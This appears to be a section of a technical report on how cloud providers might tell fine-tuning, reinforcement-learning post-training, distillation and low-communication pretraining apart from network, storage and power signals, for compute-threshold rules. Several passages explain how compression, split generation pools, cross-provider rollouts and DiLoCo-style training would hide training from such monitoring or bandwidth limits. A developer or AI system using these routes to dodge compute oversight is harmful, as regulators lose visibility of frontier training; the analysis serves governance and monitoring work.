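SAKURA internet designed SAKURAONE to continue pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens within four months. By the six-operations formula, this run would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. On 32 servers at the reference run's efficiency, it would last about 16 days, and failures would stop it one to three times. Each network card would send 34 GB per step, and the run would save full checkpoints. It would train on about four tokens per weight, more than fine-tuning usually does but far fewer than the reference run. At that level, a fourfold error in the ratio could affect whether the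 run is classified as fine-tuning or pretraining.

The project that Konishi and colleagues observed continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-70B-instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-instruct, two models already trained to follow instructions, and then fine-tuned the results to translate entries in health records into standard codes. According to the job records, the project regularly submitted jobs on 17–32 servers from mid-January to early March 2025, training various base models on various datasets. From mid-February, jobs on 3–16 servers gradually became more common, and Konishi and colleagues write that this "likely" marks the move to fine-tuning.

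The two kinds of job overlapped for about two weeks, so a provider could not have picked a single date for the change. The counts group submissions by start date and don't show how long the jobs ran or which ones were fine-tuning. In a cluster shared by several projects, a similar rise in medium-sized jobs could come from a different team.

The order of the jobs is still useful. Developers usually run small experiments before a large pretraining run and fine-tune the model afterwards, so a medium-sized job is more likely to be fine-tuning if it comes after a large run than if it comes before one.

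In the same project, accelerator use differed more clearly by job size than by type of work. The median job on 17–32 servers kept its accelerators busy 98.4% of the time. For jobs on 3–16 servers, the median ranged from 42.0% to 92.2%, depending on the exact size. But those smaller jobs included work other than fine-tuning, so the lower figures do not show that fine-tuning leaves accelerators idle.

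### Step rhythm

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) simulates how swings in a data center's power draw could disturb the electricity grid. It models these swings as less frequent in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The power rises and falls with each training step because accelerators draw less power while they wait for the gradient exchange.

| Assumption in the model | Training | Fine-tuning |
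|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of the step spent computing | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in power during communication | 30% | 80% |

These values are inputs to the simulation. Ko and Zhu took the training rhythm from grid-monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one per second, and the fine-tuning rhythm from published measurements of servers. They had no measurements from the new, very large data centers they were modelling. Researchers at AWS and Meta reviewed the results and found them consistent with their own experience.

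The ranges overlap even if they are exactly right. If all step rates within each range are equally likely, as the simulation assumes, half of the fine-tuning jobs and a fifth of the training jobs would run at 0.5 to 0.7 steps per second. The real overlap is probably much larger. The reference run takes one step every 5 seconds, or 0.2 per second, which is slower than either range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts training steps at one to ten seconds, which covers the whole fine-tuning range. Step length depends mainly on the model, the batch size and the number of accelerators, and a developer can choose the same ones for training and fine-tuning.

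The share of time spent computing has a similar weakness. Ko and Zhu give fine-tuning a larger share because it uses fewer GPUs and so spends less time communicating, but the same would be true of a small pretraining job. With a ring all-reduce, the difference should also be small, because a GPU in the eight-server example sends only 12% less data per step than one in the 256-server run.

They also describe a late stage of fine-tuning in which power stays high and steady, and attribute this to a lower learning rate. This explanation is doubtful, because the learning rate affects how much each weight changes but not how much arithmetic or communication a step needs.

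*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the same frequency ranges to generate synthetic power records, so it doesn't add independent evidence that fine-tuning is slower. The published evidence doesn't support using the step rhythm to tell fine-tuning from pretraining.

### What a job loads at the start

Fine-tuning must start by loading a trained model, while pretraining from random weights has no model to load. A large read at the start of a job may therefore indicate fine-tuning. The table compares examples for a 70-billion-parameter model, with gradients and initial weights at two bytes per value.

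| Job | Model data loaded at first start | Sent per network card per step | Full checkpoint | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 256 servers | None | 35 GB | 840 GB | Weeks to months |
| Continued pretraining, 32 servers | 140 GB | 34 GB | 840 GB | Weeks |
| Full fine-tuning, 8 servers | 140 GB | 31 GB | 840 GB | Hours to days |
| LoRA, 1 server | 140 GB | None | Under 1 GB | Minutes to hours |

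A large read at the start of a job does not distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining, because a restarted pretraining run also begins with one. The reference run would probably restart at least 18 times in 30 days. A provider whose records began halfway through the run would see a job that starts by loading a model.

The amount of data a job reads helps a little in telling fine-tuning from pretraining, because a checkpoint with the optimizer's averages is six times as large as the weights alone. But servers often load their own copies of the weights. If each of the eight fine-tuning servers read all 140 GB of weights, the total would be 1.1 TB, more than the 840 GB checkpoint. The provider would have to count each file once, which it can do only if its storage logs identify files.

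Knowing where the files came from is more useful. A restarted run reads its own recent checkpoints, while a customer who fine-tunes a public model reads files that arrived from the internet and that no earlier job on the cluster wrote. But a developer that moves a half-finished pretraining run from another cloud also brings its checkpoint in from outside, and a developer that fine-tunes its own model may read weights that its pretraining run wrote to the same storage system the day before.

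### Lines drawn by compute

An absolute threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP applies to a model's total training compute, so it doesn't require an exact line between pretraining and fine-tuning. The distinction matters more when a company modifies someone else's model, because the company may take on a developer's legal duties. The AI Act calls the developer that puts a model on the market its "provider", a separate role from the cloud provider's.

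The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification's training compute exceeds one third of the compute used to train the original model, but each case still needs its own assessment. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

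The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore be easier to cross with a large model. The criterion is based on the number of operations, so a long LoRA run counts even though it leaves the original weights unchanged.

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold for another company that modifies the model is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A continued pretraining run on 300 billion tokens would use only 2% of the original compute, although its traffic would look like pretraining. On 32 servers, continued pretraining would take about nine months to reach the threshold.

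If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The 300-billion-token run would use nearly four times the lower threshold. The same work could therefore count as a major modification of an undocumented model but only a minor one of a well-documented model.

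The line also applies only to other companies. The Commission treats all later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, which begins with the large pretraining run. If the original developer ran the same continued pretraining job, it would add to the original model's total instead of creating a new model.

### What a cloud provider would have to know

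To apply the one-third criterion, a cloud provider would have to know which model the customer started from. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can't verify details as fine as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. Traffic and storage records can narrow down the starting model by size, but they would not reliably separate SAKURAONE's two base models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters.

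Exact file sizes could be a better signal. If a customer downloads a public model and stores the files unchanged, their sizes might match the published ones to the byte. The sizes would no longer match if the customer converted the files to another format or split them differently.

The provider would also need the original model's training compute, which many developers don't publish. It would have to know whether the customer is the original developer or works on the developer's behalf, which depends on contracts rather than traffic. It would also have to decide which jobs contributed to the final modified model. The project on SAKURAONE trained various combinations of models and data, so its total compute would overstate what any one result used.

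Errors in the compute estimate also matter when a run is close to the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. If a customer used the reference run to continue pretraining Llama 3.1 70B, it would use 29% of the original compute, which is below the threshold. A cloud provider that assumed 40% utilization, instead of the actual 35%, would estimate almost exactly one third. At an assumed 50%, it would estimate 42% and wrongly report that the run had crossed the threshold.

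Small jobs are much easier to rule out. A server with eight H100s running at their full 16-bit peak would need more than eight years to reach one third of Llama 3.1 70B's training compute, so a provider can tell from the allocation record alone that a customer who rents one for a month won't reach that threshold. At full speed, the same server could reach the lower fixed threshold in about seven weeks.

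## Reinforcement learning, which mixes generation with training

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning post-training can use most of its machines to generate text. A provider that labelled each server separately would probably mistake this single job for a large inference workload and a separate, small training job.

### The loop

The customer's software generates rollouts, scores them, updates the weights, copies the new weights to the accelerators that generate rollouts, and repeats the cycle. It usually produces several rollouts for each prompt, so 512 prompts with eight responses each give 4,096 rollouts.

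*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists three ways to score a model's answers: fixed rules (such as whether an answer matches the known solution), a separately trained reward model, and a stronger language model that acts as judge. For coding tasks, the software has to run the model's code. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the coding company Poolside, describes starting a container, a small isolated environment, for every rollout. If the code passes the tests, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0 or slightly negative. Several thousand containers exist at any moment. A provider could notice so many short-lived containers, but a company that sells coding agents would create them too.

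The update depends on how a rollout compares with others for the same prompt. Poolside uses

A = r − b

where r is the rollout's reward and b the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, weighted by length. The update makes the tokens of a rollout with positive A more likely and those of a rollout with negative A less likely.

Zhou and colleagues report that one pass through the loop, called a round, takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour, while a pretraining step takes seconds. A round can contain several training steps. In one of the group's production runs, the software split each batch of rollouts into eight smaller batches.

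Suppose a customer post-trains the 70-billion-parameter reference model on 512 H100s. Each round produces 4,096 rollouts of 8,000 tokens, about 33 million tokens in total, and trains on them in eight steps. The rollout length is realistic, since the mathematics tasks that Zhou and colleagues recorded averaged 9,839 output tokens.

### Why generation takes most of the accelerator time

The formulas for training compute give about 2PT operations for generating T tokens with a model of P parameters, and about 6PT for an update on the same tokens. In the example, generation takes 4.6 × 10^18 operations per round and the updates take 1.4 × 10^19, so generation is only a quarter of the total.

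It takes far more than a quarter of the time, because memory speed limits decoding. If generation runs at 5% of the chip's peak speed and training at 40%, the ratio of accelerator time is

(2PT / 0.05) / (6PT / 0.40) ≈ 2.7

and generation takes 73% of the total. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%.

| Generation speed, share of peak | Generation time relative to updates | Generation's share of accelerator time |
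|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 40% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, assumes hardware utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning as a whole and 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. At 5%, the eight-GPU server in the example would generate about 2,800 tokens a second. It would need about 18% to reach the 10,000 tokens a second assumed earlier for bulk inference.

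The formula also leaves out some work. *CTRL* (2026) describes a common algorithm in which the trainer first computes the probabilities that an earlier version of the model gave to each token. This extra forward pass raises the trainer's share to 8PT.

Several studies have measured how long generation takes when updates have to wait for it. *History Rhymes* (2025) covers the training of a mathematics model and a coding model, *RollPacker* (2025) covers a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 32 GPUs, and *ROSE* (2026) covers agents that use tools. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed 60 training rounds of a 32-billion-parameter model, using prompt and answer lengths from a production service.

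| Source | Workload | Share of the round spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Code | Over 80% |
| *ROSE* | Agents | Over 70% |
| *RollPacker* | Three tasks | About 70% |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Long chains of reasoning | 58% |
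| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Ordinary answer lengths | 49% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Some video tasks | 30–40% |

Long answers explain the high figures. Video tasks have long inputs and short answers, so they involve little token-by-token generation.

These are shares of elapsed time, including time when some accelerators sit idle. The trainer cannot start until the longest rollout ends, and a few rollouts are much longer than the rest. In *ROSE*, three quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. If updates ran at 40% of peak, a 91% share for generation would mean that generation averaged only about 1.3% of peak, including idle GPUs.

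### Taking turns on the same accelerators

In the simplest arrangement, all the accelerators generate, then all of them train. Zhou and colleagues describe two production runs of this kind, on 256 and 128 GPUs, each with a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most large-scale implementations for language models still alternate between the two phases, but it cites a 2022 source for this.

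On the example's 512 GPUs, generation would take about three minutes and the eight training steps just over one minute. During generation, each server holds a complete copy of the model, and the RDMA network carries almost no traffic. During training, each card sends 34 GB every 8.5 seconds, or about 32 Gb/s on average. Counters read once a minute would therefore show a repeating pattern of three low readings and one high one. The average over a whole round is about 9 Gb/s, a sixth of the average in the reference pretraining run.

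When training and generation share GPUs, the new weights are already on the accelerators that need them, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that copying usually stays within a process or a server. The provider's switches would then carry no weight copies, and the sign of reinforcement learning is the alternation between generation and training.

The alternation between generation and training can be irregular. In the image-understanding run that Zhou and colleagues examined, one training step had sequences of 435 tokens and another had sequences of 31,280, and throughput ranged from 0.8 to 341 tokens per GPU per second. The gradient bursts within a training phase are therefore much less evenly spaced than in pretraining. Large mixture-of-experts models also produce network traffic during generation, which is otherwise quiet. One of the two production runs spread its experts over 16 GPUs during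 generation, which is two servers if each holds eight.

Accelerator readings show the same phase changes. *RollPacker* recorded GPU utilization that peaked near 80% at the start of generation and dropped to zero on each GPU once that GPU's rollouts ended. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that idle and inefficient time takes up 17–40% of GPU-hours in each round, partly because the software must move training and generation data in and out of GPU memory at every switch between the two phases.

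*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared several kinds of work directly, though on a very small scale, by having an AI agent carry out six AI-development tasks on its own. Pretraining kept its four GPUs busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. The traces cover the agent's whole session, so some of the gaps between bursts may be times when it was writing code.

Alternating between generation and training wastes machines, so developers have good reason to avoid it. *CTRL* does both at the same time on the same GPUs. In such a job, a provider would have to pick out irregular gradient bursts from the traffic that generation produces.

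### Separate pools in lockstep

Developers can also put training and generation on separate pools of accelerators. Each pool can then run software suited to its work and never has to swap data in and out of memory.

If the pools work strictly in turn, one is always idle. Suppose 384 of the example's 512 GPUs generate and 128 train. Generation takes about 4 minutes and the updates about 4.5, so a round takes 8.5 minutes and each pool is idle for roughly half of it. *RollArt* (2025) adds that the generating machines must wait while the new weights cross the network, and that this wait grows with the size of the model.

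*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) shortens each round by starting training on finished rollouts while the generators are still producing others. The generators' weights change only once the batch is complete, so all rollouts in a batch come from the same version of the model. The training and generation pools are both busy most of the time, and the provider would see the weights sent to the generators once per round, while generation is stopped.

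### Separate pools running asynchronously

In an asynchronous system, the generators work continuously, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough rollouts are ready. *Part II* (2025), which presents the ROLL Flash system, compares this to a producer and a consumer that share a queue.

The drawback is that some rollouts come from outdated weights. The trainer corrects for this by comparing how likely each token is under the current weights and under the weights that generated it, and it usually limits how old a rollout may be. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one server for each pool. Allowing rollouts to lag the current weights by up to eight versions cut the run from 52 hours to 34, and scores on three mathematics tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

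Several recent models used such systems. Poolside gave its generating pool two to three times as many GPUs as its training pool, so 67% to 75% of the accelerators generated rollouts, close to the 73% calculated for the example. It allowed rollouts to lag by up to ten training steps, but with this ratio they never reached the limit. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with two GPU pools. *DORA* (2026) reports training a mixture-of-experts model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of accelerators.

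With 128 of the example's GPUs training continuously, the provider would see gradient bursts of 33 GB per GPU about every 34 seconds. The other 384 would look like a cluster doing bulk inference, with no users and almost no traffic between servers. Seen separately, the two pools would look like a modest fine-tuning job and an inference customer, but the copies of the weights sent from the first to the second connect them.

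### Copying the weights

The 384 generating GPUs hold 48 replicas of the 140 GB model, so the software distributes 6.7 TB each round. Each of these GPUs receives 17.5 GB, which takes 0.35 seconds at full speed. The 33 million tokens of rollouts sent back amount to about 130 MB of text, roughly 50,000 times less.

Few other workloads combine these features:

- The data flows from a small group of machines to a larger one.
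- Every replica receives the same number of bytes.
- The transfer repeats every few minutes for as long as the job lasts.

Like weight transfers in reinforcement learning, KV-cache transfers go mainly in one direction, but their sizes depend on the length of the prompts. An ordinary inference service loads a full set of weights when a server starts or the operator releases a new model, which is far less often than reinforcement learning transfers them.

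Published weight-transfer times range from about a second to more than a minute. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software that sent the weights of Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in 1.2 seconds. The paper reports that earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of comparable size. The trainer converted the weights to one byte each, so a copy was about 1 TB. If each copy was split across 32 GPUs, each GPU received about 31 GB, at an average of more than 200 Gb/s.

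*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a slower process that may be more typical. After every training step, the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to each of six groups of generating GPUs. The network could deliver that to a server in about 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading the weights makes the update take 15–18 seconds, during which generation stops. Each group receives roughly 16 GB a second on average during the update, so a counter read every second would show a plateau of moderate traffic instead of a spike.

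The interval between weight transfers also varies. Poolside sends new weights after every two training steps, which in the example would be about every 68 seconds and average 2 Gb/s per receiving card. The Solar Open 2 trainer sends them whenever it publishes a new version. The generators pause, then recompute the KV caches of unfinished rollouts, because caches from the old weights no longer match. A provider that measures power might see a dip at each copy, followed by a burst of prefill.

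Some designs spread the weight transfers out over time. *Laminar* (2025) keeps the newest weights in the main memory of relay machines, and each generator fetches them when it is ready. The trainer stops for only 1.4 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model. Because the generators update at different times, the provider would see no single burst of traffic. *DORA* keeps several versions of the model in use at once, which should have a similar effect. Over an hour, though, each generator would still receive the full weights many times.

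A system can also pass the weights through storage, which is slower but makes it easier to add or remove generators. Zhou and colleagues list this as a common method. In the example, the trainer would write a 140 GB file in every round and the 48 replicas would each read it, for a total of 6.7 TB read. A pretraining run also writes at regular intervals, but its checkpoints are six times as large and it rarely reads them back. Frequent writes of weight-sized files that many machines immediately read are a strong sign of reinforcement learning.

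Compression is the biggest threat to all these signatures. *SparseRL-Sync* sends only what has changed since the last copy. This cuts the data by a factor of 32 to 54, or about 100 with further compression, and the receivers end up with exactly the same weights as they would from a full copy. The method probably works because many small changes disappear when the software rounds weights to 16 bits. At a factor of 100, a copy of the example model shrinks from 140 GB to 1.4 GB, or 67 GB per round for all 48 replicas. The transfers would still go from the training pool to every replica at regular intervals, but a provider looking for model-sized transfers would miss them.

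### What should count as training compute

If the provider applied 40% utilization to all 512 GPUs, it would estimate 5.5 × 10^19 operations per round, three times the true 1.8 × 10^19. If it can tell the pools apart, it can apply a lower utilization to the generation pool.

Whoever sets the rule must still decide whether the rollouts count. One option is to count only the updates, since only they change the weights. That total is easy to calculate from the number of tokens the model trained on. It also means no one has to establish what each generated token was for, which matters when the same chips can serve customers and produce rollouts.

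The case for counting rollouts as part of training is that without them there is nothing to train on. Even failed rollouts contribute to the update. In Poolside's formula, a rollout with a low reward lowers the average that the others are compared with, and the update makes its own tokens less likely. A rule that ignored generation would also favour methods that generate a lot and update little, whatever their effect on the model's abilities.

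If the developer trains once on every rollout, counting generation raises the total by only a third, from 6PT to 8PT. The increase is larger if the developer discards some rollouts. If it keeps one in ten, generation takes 20PT and the total is 26PT, more than four times the 6PT for updates alone.

The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, developers use a broader definition that includes the generation of private synthetic data. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but rollouts are private text that a model generates for training, so the broader definition most naturally includes them. Whether the narrower one does is open to argument. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, but the guidelines don't specify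 whether running that model to score rollouts counts.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, explicitly mentions reinforcement learning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The model updates in reinforcement learning therefore count, but the law is less clear about the generation, which an enforcer could treat as part of reinforcement learning or as separate inference. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

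Industry guidance doesn't settle whether rollouts count as training compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving out recomputed activations because they save memory without making the model more capable. By that reasoning rollouts should count, since they do make it more capable. But the brief also leaves out discarded versions of a model and doesn't mention rollouts, discarded or not. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the compute a project uses.

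The dispute makes little difference in the example. A run of 1,000 rounds would take about three days and use 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP including rollouts, or 1% of the reference pretraining run. Epoch AI writes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that synthetic data and post-training for reasoning can now use significant compute that rules often miss. Counting rollouts could put a model over a threshold if its pretraining stopped just below the line or its post-training is very large.

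### Rollouts made at another site

The generating pool needs a fast network only to receive weights, so a developer could rent the pool from a different company. Only one full copy of the weights has to travel between the sites in each round, because machines at the other end can pass it to one another. In the example, that is 140 GB every 4.5 minutes, or about 4 Gb/s, which hundredfold compression would cut to about 40 Mb/s. The text of the rollouts comes back at 4 Mb/s.

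Ansari notes that workload classification becomes less accurate when training spreads across providers. The training provider would see a 128-GPU job that sends out data at regular intervals. The generating provider would have three quarters of the accelerators but see no gradients. Its best evidence would be model-sized transfers that arrive every few minutes and spread to all its replicas. If the developer compresses the model copies, the transfers may be too small to stand out, but they would still arrive at regular intervals and spread to every replica.

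This also weakens a proposal for international agreements. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips (128 per group, for example) so that text can pass in and out but gradients can't. Sixteen servers each streaming 10,000 tokens a second to users, with 200 bytes of formatting per token, would need about 260 Mb/s. At a limit of 300 Mb/s, an ordinary gradient exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about two hours per step. Sending a full copy of the weights would take an hour, but sending a compressed copy would take 37 seconds, which is fast enough for the example's rounds.

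Such a group can also hold a whole reinforcement-learning job, like the 128-GPU run that Zhou and colleagues recorded. Scher and Thiergart designed the limit with pretraining in mind and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training.

### Learning from live users

Customer traffic and rollouts can use the same machines. *ROSE* places rollouts on GPUs that serve users. Poolside uses one software library for customer requests and rollouts, and its model trains with the same tools that customers use. If rollouts filled the quiet hours of a service, they would flatten its daily cycle and make the service look like bulk inference. The provider would still see the data exchanged with users, but could learn nothing about the rollouts from it.

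A developer could also treat users' conversations as rollouts. The closest well-documented case is ByteDance's recommender systems, where Huang and colleagues measured an average parameter-server message of 20 KB in one training workload. A language model that learned from its users would more likely receive new weights in bulk than in such small messages.

In either case, the generating machines would be running a service, so they would look exactly like one. The remaining signs of training would be a separate training pool and the stream of new weights from it into the service. Frequent copies of the weights would be hard to explain as ordinary releases, but if the developer updated the model only once a day, a provider could hardly distinguish the copy from a routine software update.

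Compute is also harder to count. The chips would have answered the users anyway, which is a reason to count only the compute used for updates. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to activities intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", and a service with users is already deployed. However, the Commission treats later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so reading that phrase as an exemption would be risky.

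### Distillation from generated text

Distillation trains one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. The generation job and the training job can run months apart. Only text passes from the first to the second, so no weights need to be copied between them.

The amount of generation can be large. Poolside drew about 13% of the pretraining mix for its smaller model from a pool of some 4.4 trillion generated tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second per server, the reference cluster's 256 servers would need about 20 days to produce that pool. Generating it with a dense 70-billion-parameter model would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the reference pretraining run. The text would take up only about 18 TB.

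A provider that hosted both jobs would see weeks of bulk inference generating text, then a training run on that text. Storage logs could connect the two if they identify files. If the text came from another company's model hosted elsewhere, the provider hosting the training would see only an ordinary dataset arrive from the internet, and records of the generation would be with whoever hosted that model. Ansari lists distillation, which trains one model on another's output, among the ways around compute thresholds.

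Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the new model has to count the compute used to generate private text, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. The developer therefore has to know where its text came from, and a cloud provider can't learn that from byte counts.

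One form of distillation, called on-policy distillation, has the same signature as reinforcement learning. The model in training generates the text and stronger models evaluate it, a method the developers of Solar Open 2 used to combine several specialist models into one. The generators need fresh weights as training proceeds, so a provider could look for the same repeated copies of the weights from a small pool of machines to a larger one.

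## Training methods that communicate less

Developers can also spread pretraining itself over groups of machines that seldom exchange data, which weakens the clearest signature a provider has.

In ordinary pretraining, the 256 replicas of the reference run act like one machine processing one very large batch, which makes the result easy to predict. But replicas can let their weights diverge for a while and still produce a good model if they combine them from time to time.

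### Inner and outer loops

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, turned this idea into a method for language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. DiLoCo divides the accelerators into groups, each with at least one full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and then repeats this cycle:

1. All groups start from the same weights, θ.
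2. In the inner loop, each group trains alone for H steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Accelerators within a group still exchange gradients at every step.
3. Each group i works out how far its weights have moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The groups average these changes.
5. In the outer loop, a second optimizer treats the average as a gradient and applies it to θ. All groups continue from the result.

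The simplest outer update replaces θ with the average of the groups' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into each new one. If H is 1 and the inner optimizer is plain gradient descent, the procedure is ordinary synchronous training. A provider therefore sees the synchronous signature when the developer sets H to 1, but developers can choose other values.

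The main test used eight workers, a model of 150 million parameters and H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), while synchronous training with the same compute reached 15.30. The comparison probably favors DiLoCo slightly, because the researchers tuned its outer optimizer and left the other settings alone. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

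Adding workers helped less and less. With 64 workers instead of eight, the experiment used eight times the compute, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### The reference run in eight groups

Suppose the reference run splits its 2,048 H100s into eight groups of 256 and sets H to 100. Each group has 32 replicas. Inside a group, each accelerator sends 34 GB of gradients every 5 seconds, almost as much as the 35 GB it sent before the split.

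Each accelerator averages its eighth of the model with its counterparts in the seven other groups. This takes about 31 GB, as in the eight-server fine-tuning job, but happens only once every 500 seconds, or about 0.06 GB/s on average. In the original run, the cluster-wide exchange used 7 GB/s.

Better software would send even less, because the 32 replicas in a group hold identical weights and the group needs to send only one copy of its changes. The whole group would then send 245 GB per exchange, an average of 3.9 Gb/s, which is about a hundredth of what a single network card can carry.

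A provider that reads its port counters once a minute would see almost no difference between this run and the original. Each card still averages about 54 Gb/s, and even the wasteful version of the exchange between groups raises only one reading in eight, by 7 or 8%. The provider would also get the right parameter count from the traffic inside any group. But it could get the number of jobs wrong. The Huawei Cloud system that Jiang and colleagues tested identifies jobs from one minute of traffic, and a randomly chosen minute has only about a 12% chance of containing an exchange between groups. If the minute doesn't contain one, the system would presumably report eight 256-GPU jobs, each using an eighth of the true compute.

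### Overlapped, asynchronous and compressed versions

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic between groups but sends it all at once, so it still needs a fast link for a short time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that removes most of this peak in traffic by splitting the model into fragments and synchronizing each one at a different point in the cycle. Training continues while the groups exchange a fragment, and they apply the result a few steps later. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this method needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism when it also sends values in four bits.

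Streaming DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removes that requirement. Each group trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects a fragment from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, applies the outer update and sends the fragment back. In the experiments, the syncer usually needed only one ready group to proceed, but it waited briefly for others to join.

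These experiments used 24 fragments and a 24-step cycle, so every group sent and received one fragment at every step. This replaces the burst every few minutes with a small, nearly constant flow. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and gives up exact agreement across all groups, so the groups may never all have the same weights at the same time.

Compression reduces the traffic further. Quantization sends each value in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the values, either the largest or a random selection. Many systems also store the omitted data and add it to a later message, which limits the harm to training. CocktailSGD combined these techniques to make gradients 117 times smaller without hurting the result, but only in fine-tuning.

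Pretraining appears to tolerate less compression. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that, with a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to four raised the loss on held-out text by 0.09%, while two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%. The paper suggests trying more advanced schemes, so four bits may not be the limit.

The table shows what each of the eight groups in the reference run would send to the others, assuming each sends only one copy and hosts its own part of any syncer.

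| Method | Sent per group | Average rate | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization | 245 GB | 390 Gb/s | Every 5 seconds |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 245 GB | 3.9 Gb/s | Every 500 seconds |
| 24 fragments, 16-bit values | 10 GB | 16 Gb/s | Nearly constant |
| 24 fragments, 4-bit values | 2.6 GB | 4 Gb/s | Nearly constant |

### Experiments so far

Before these methods, most models could not practically be trained on machines far apart. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home connections, which upload at around 60 Mb/s, would take about 5,000 years. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. The machines trained independently for about 38 minutes between synchronizations, which took 7 minutes each.

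| Test | Parameters | Exchange between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | Everything, every 500 steps | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 with full synchronization |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Everything, every 100 steps, in 8 bits | Scores like those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with similar compute |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | One fragment per step, eight groups | 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% |
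| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | One fragment per step, eight groups across the United States | About as fast as in a single data center |

The 12-billion-parameter run matters most to a cloud provider because its groups were physically far apart. Douillard's post announcing the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that they were in four US regions joined by links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a conventional run would have arranged for more bandwidth.

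The amount of extra compute these methods need is less settled. Epoch AI used the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that training across eight groups instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. The reference run would then need 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP across eight groups instead of 1.8 × 10^24. If each further eightfold increase in groups had the same effect, a run across 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a centralized one.

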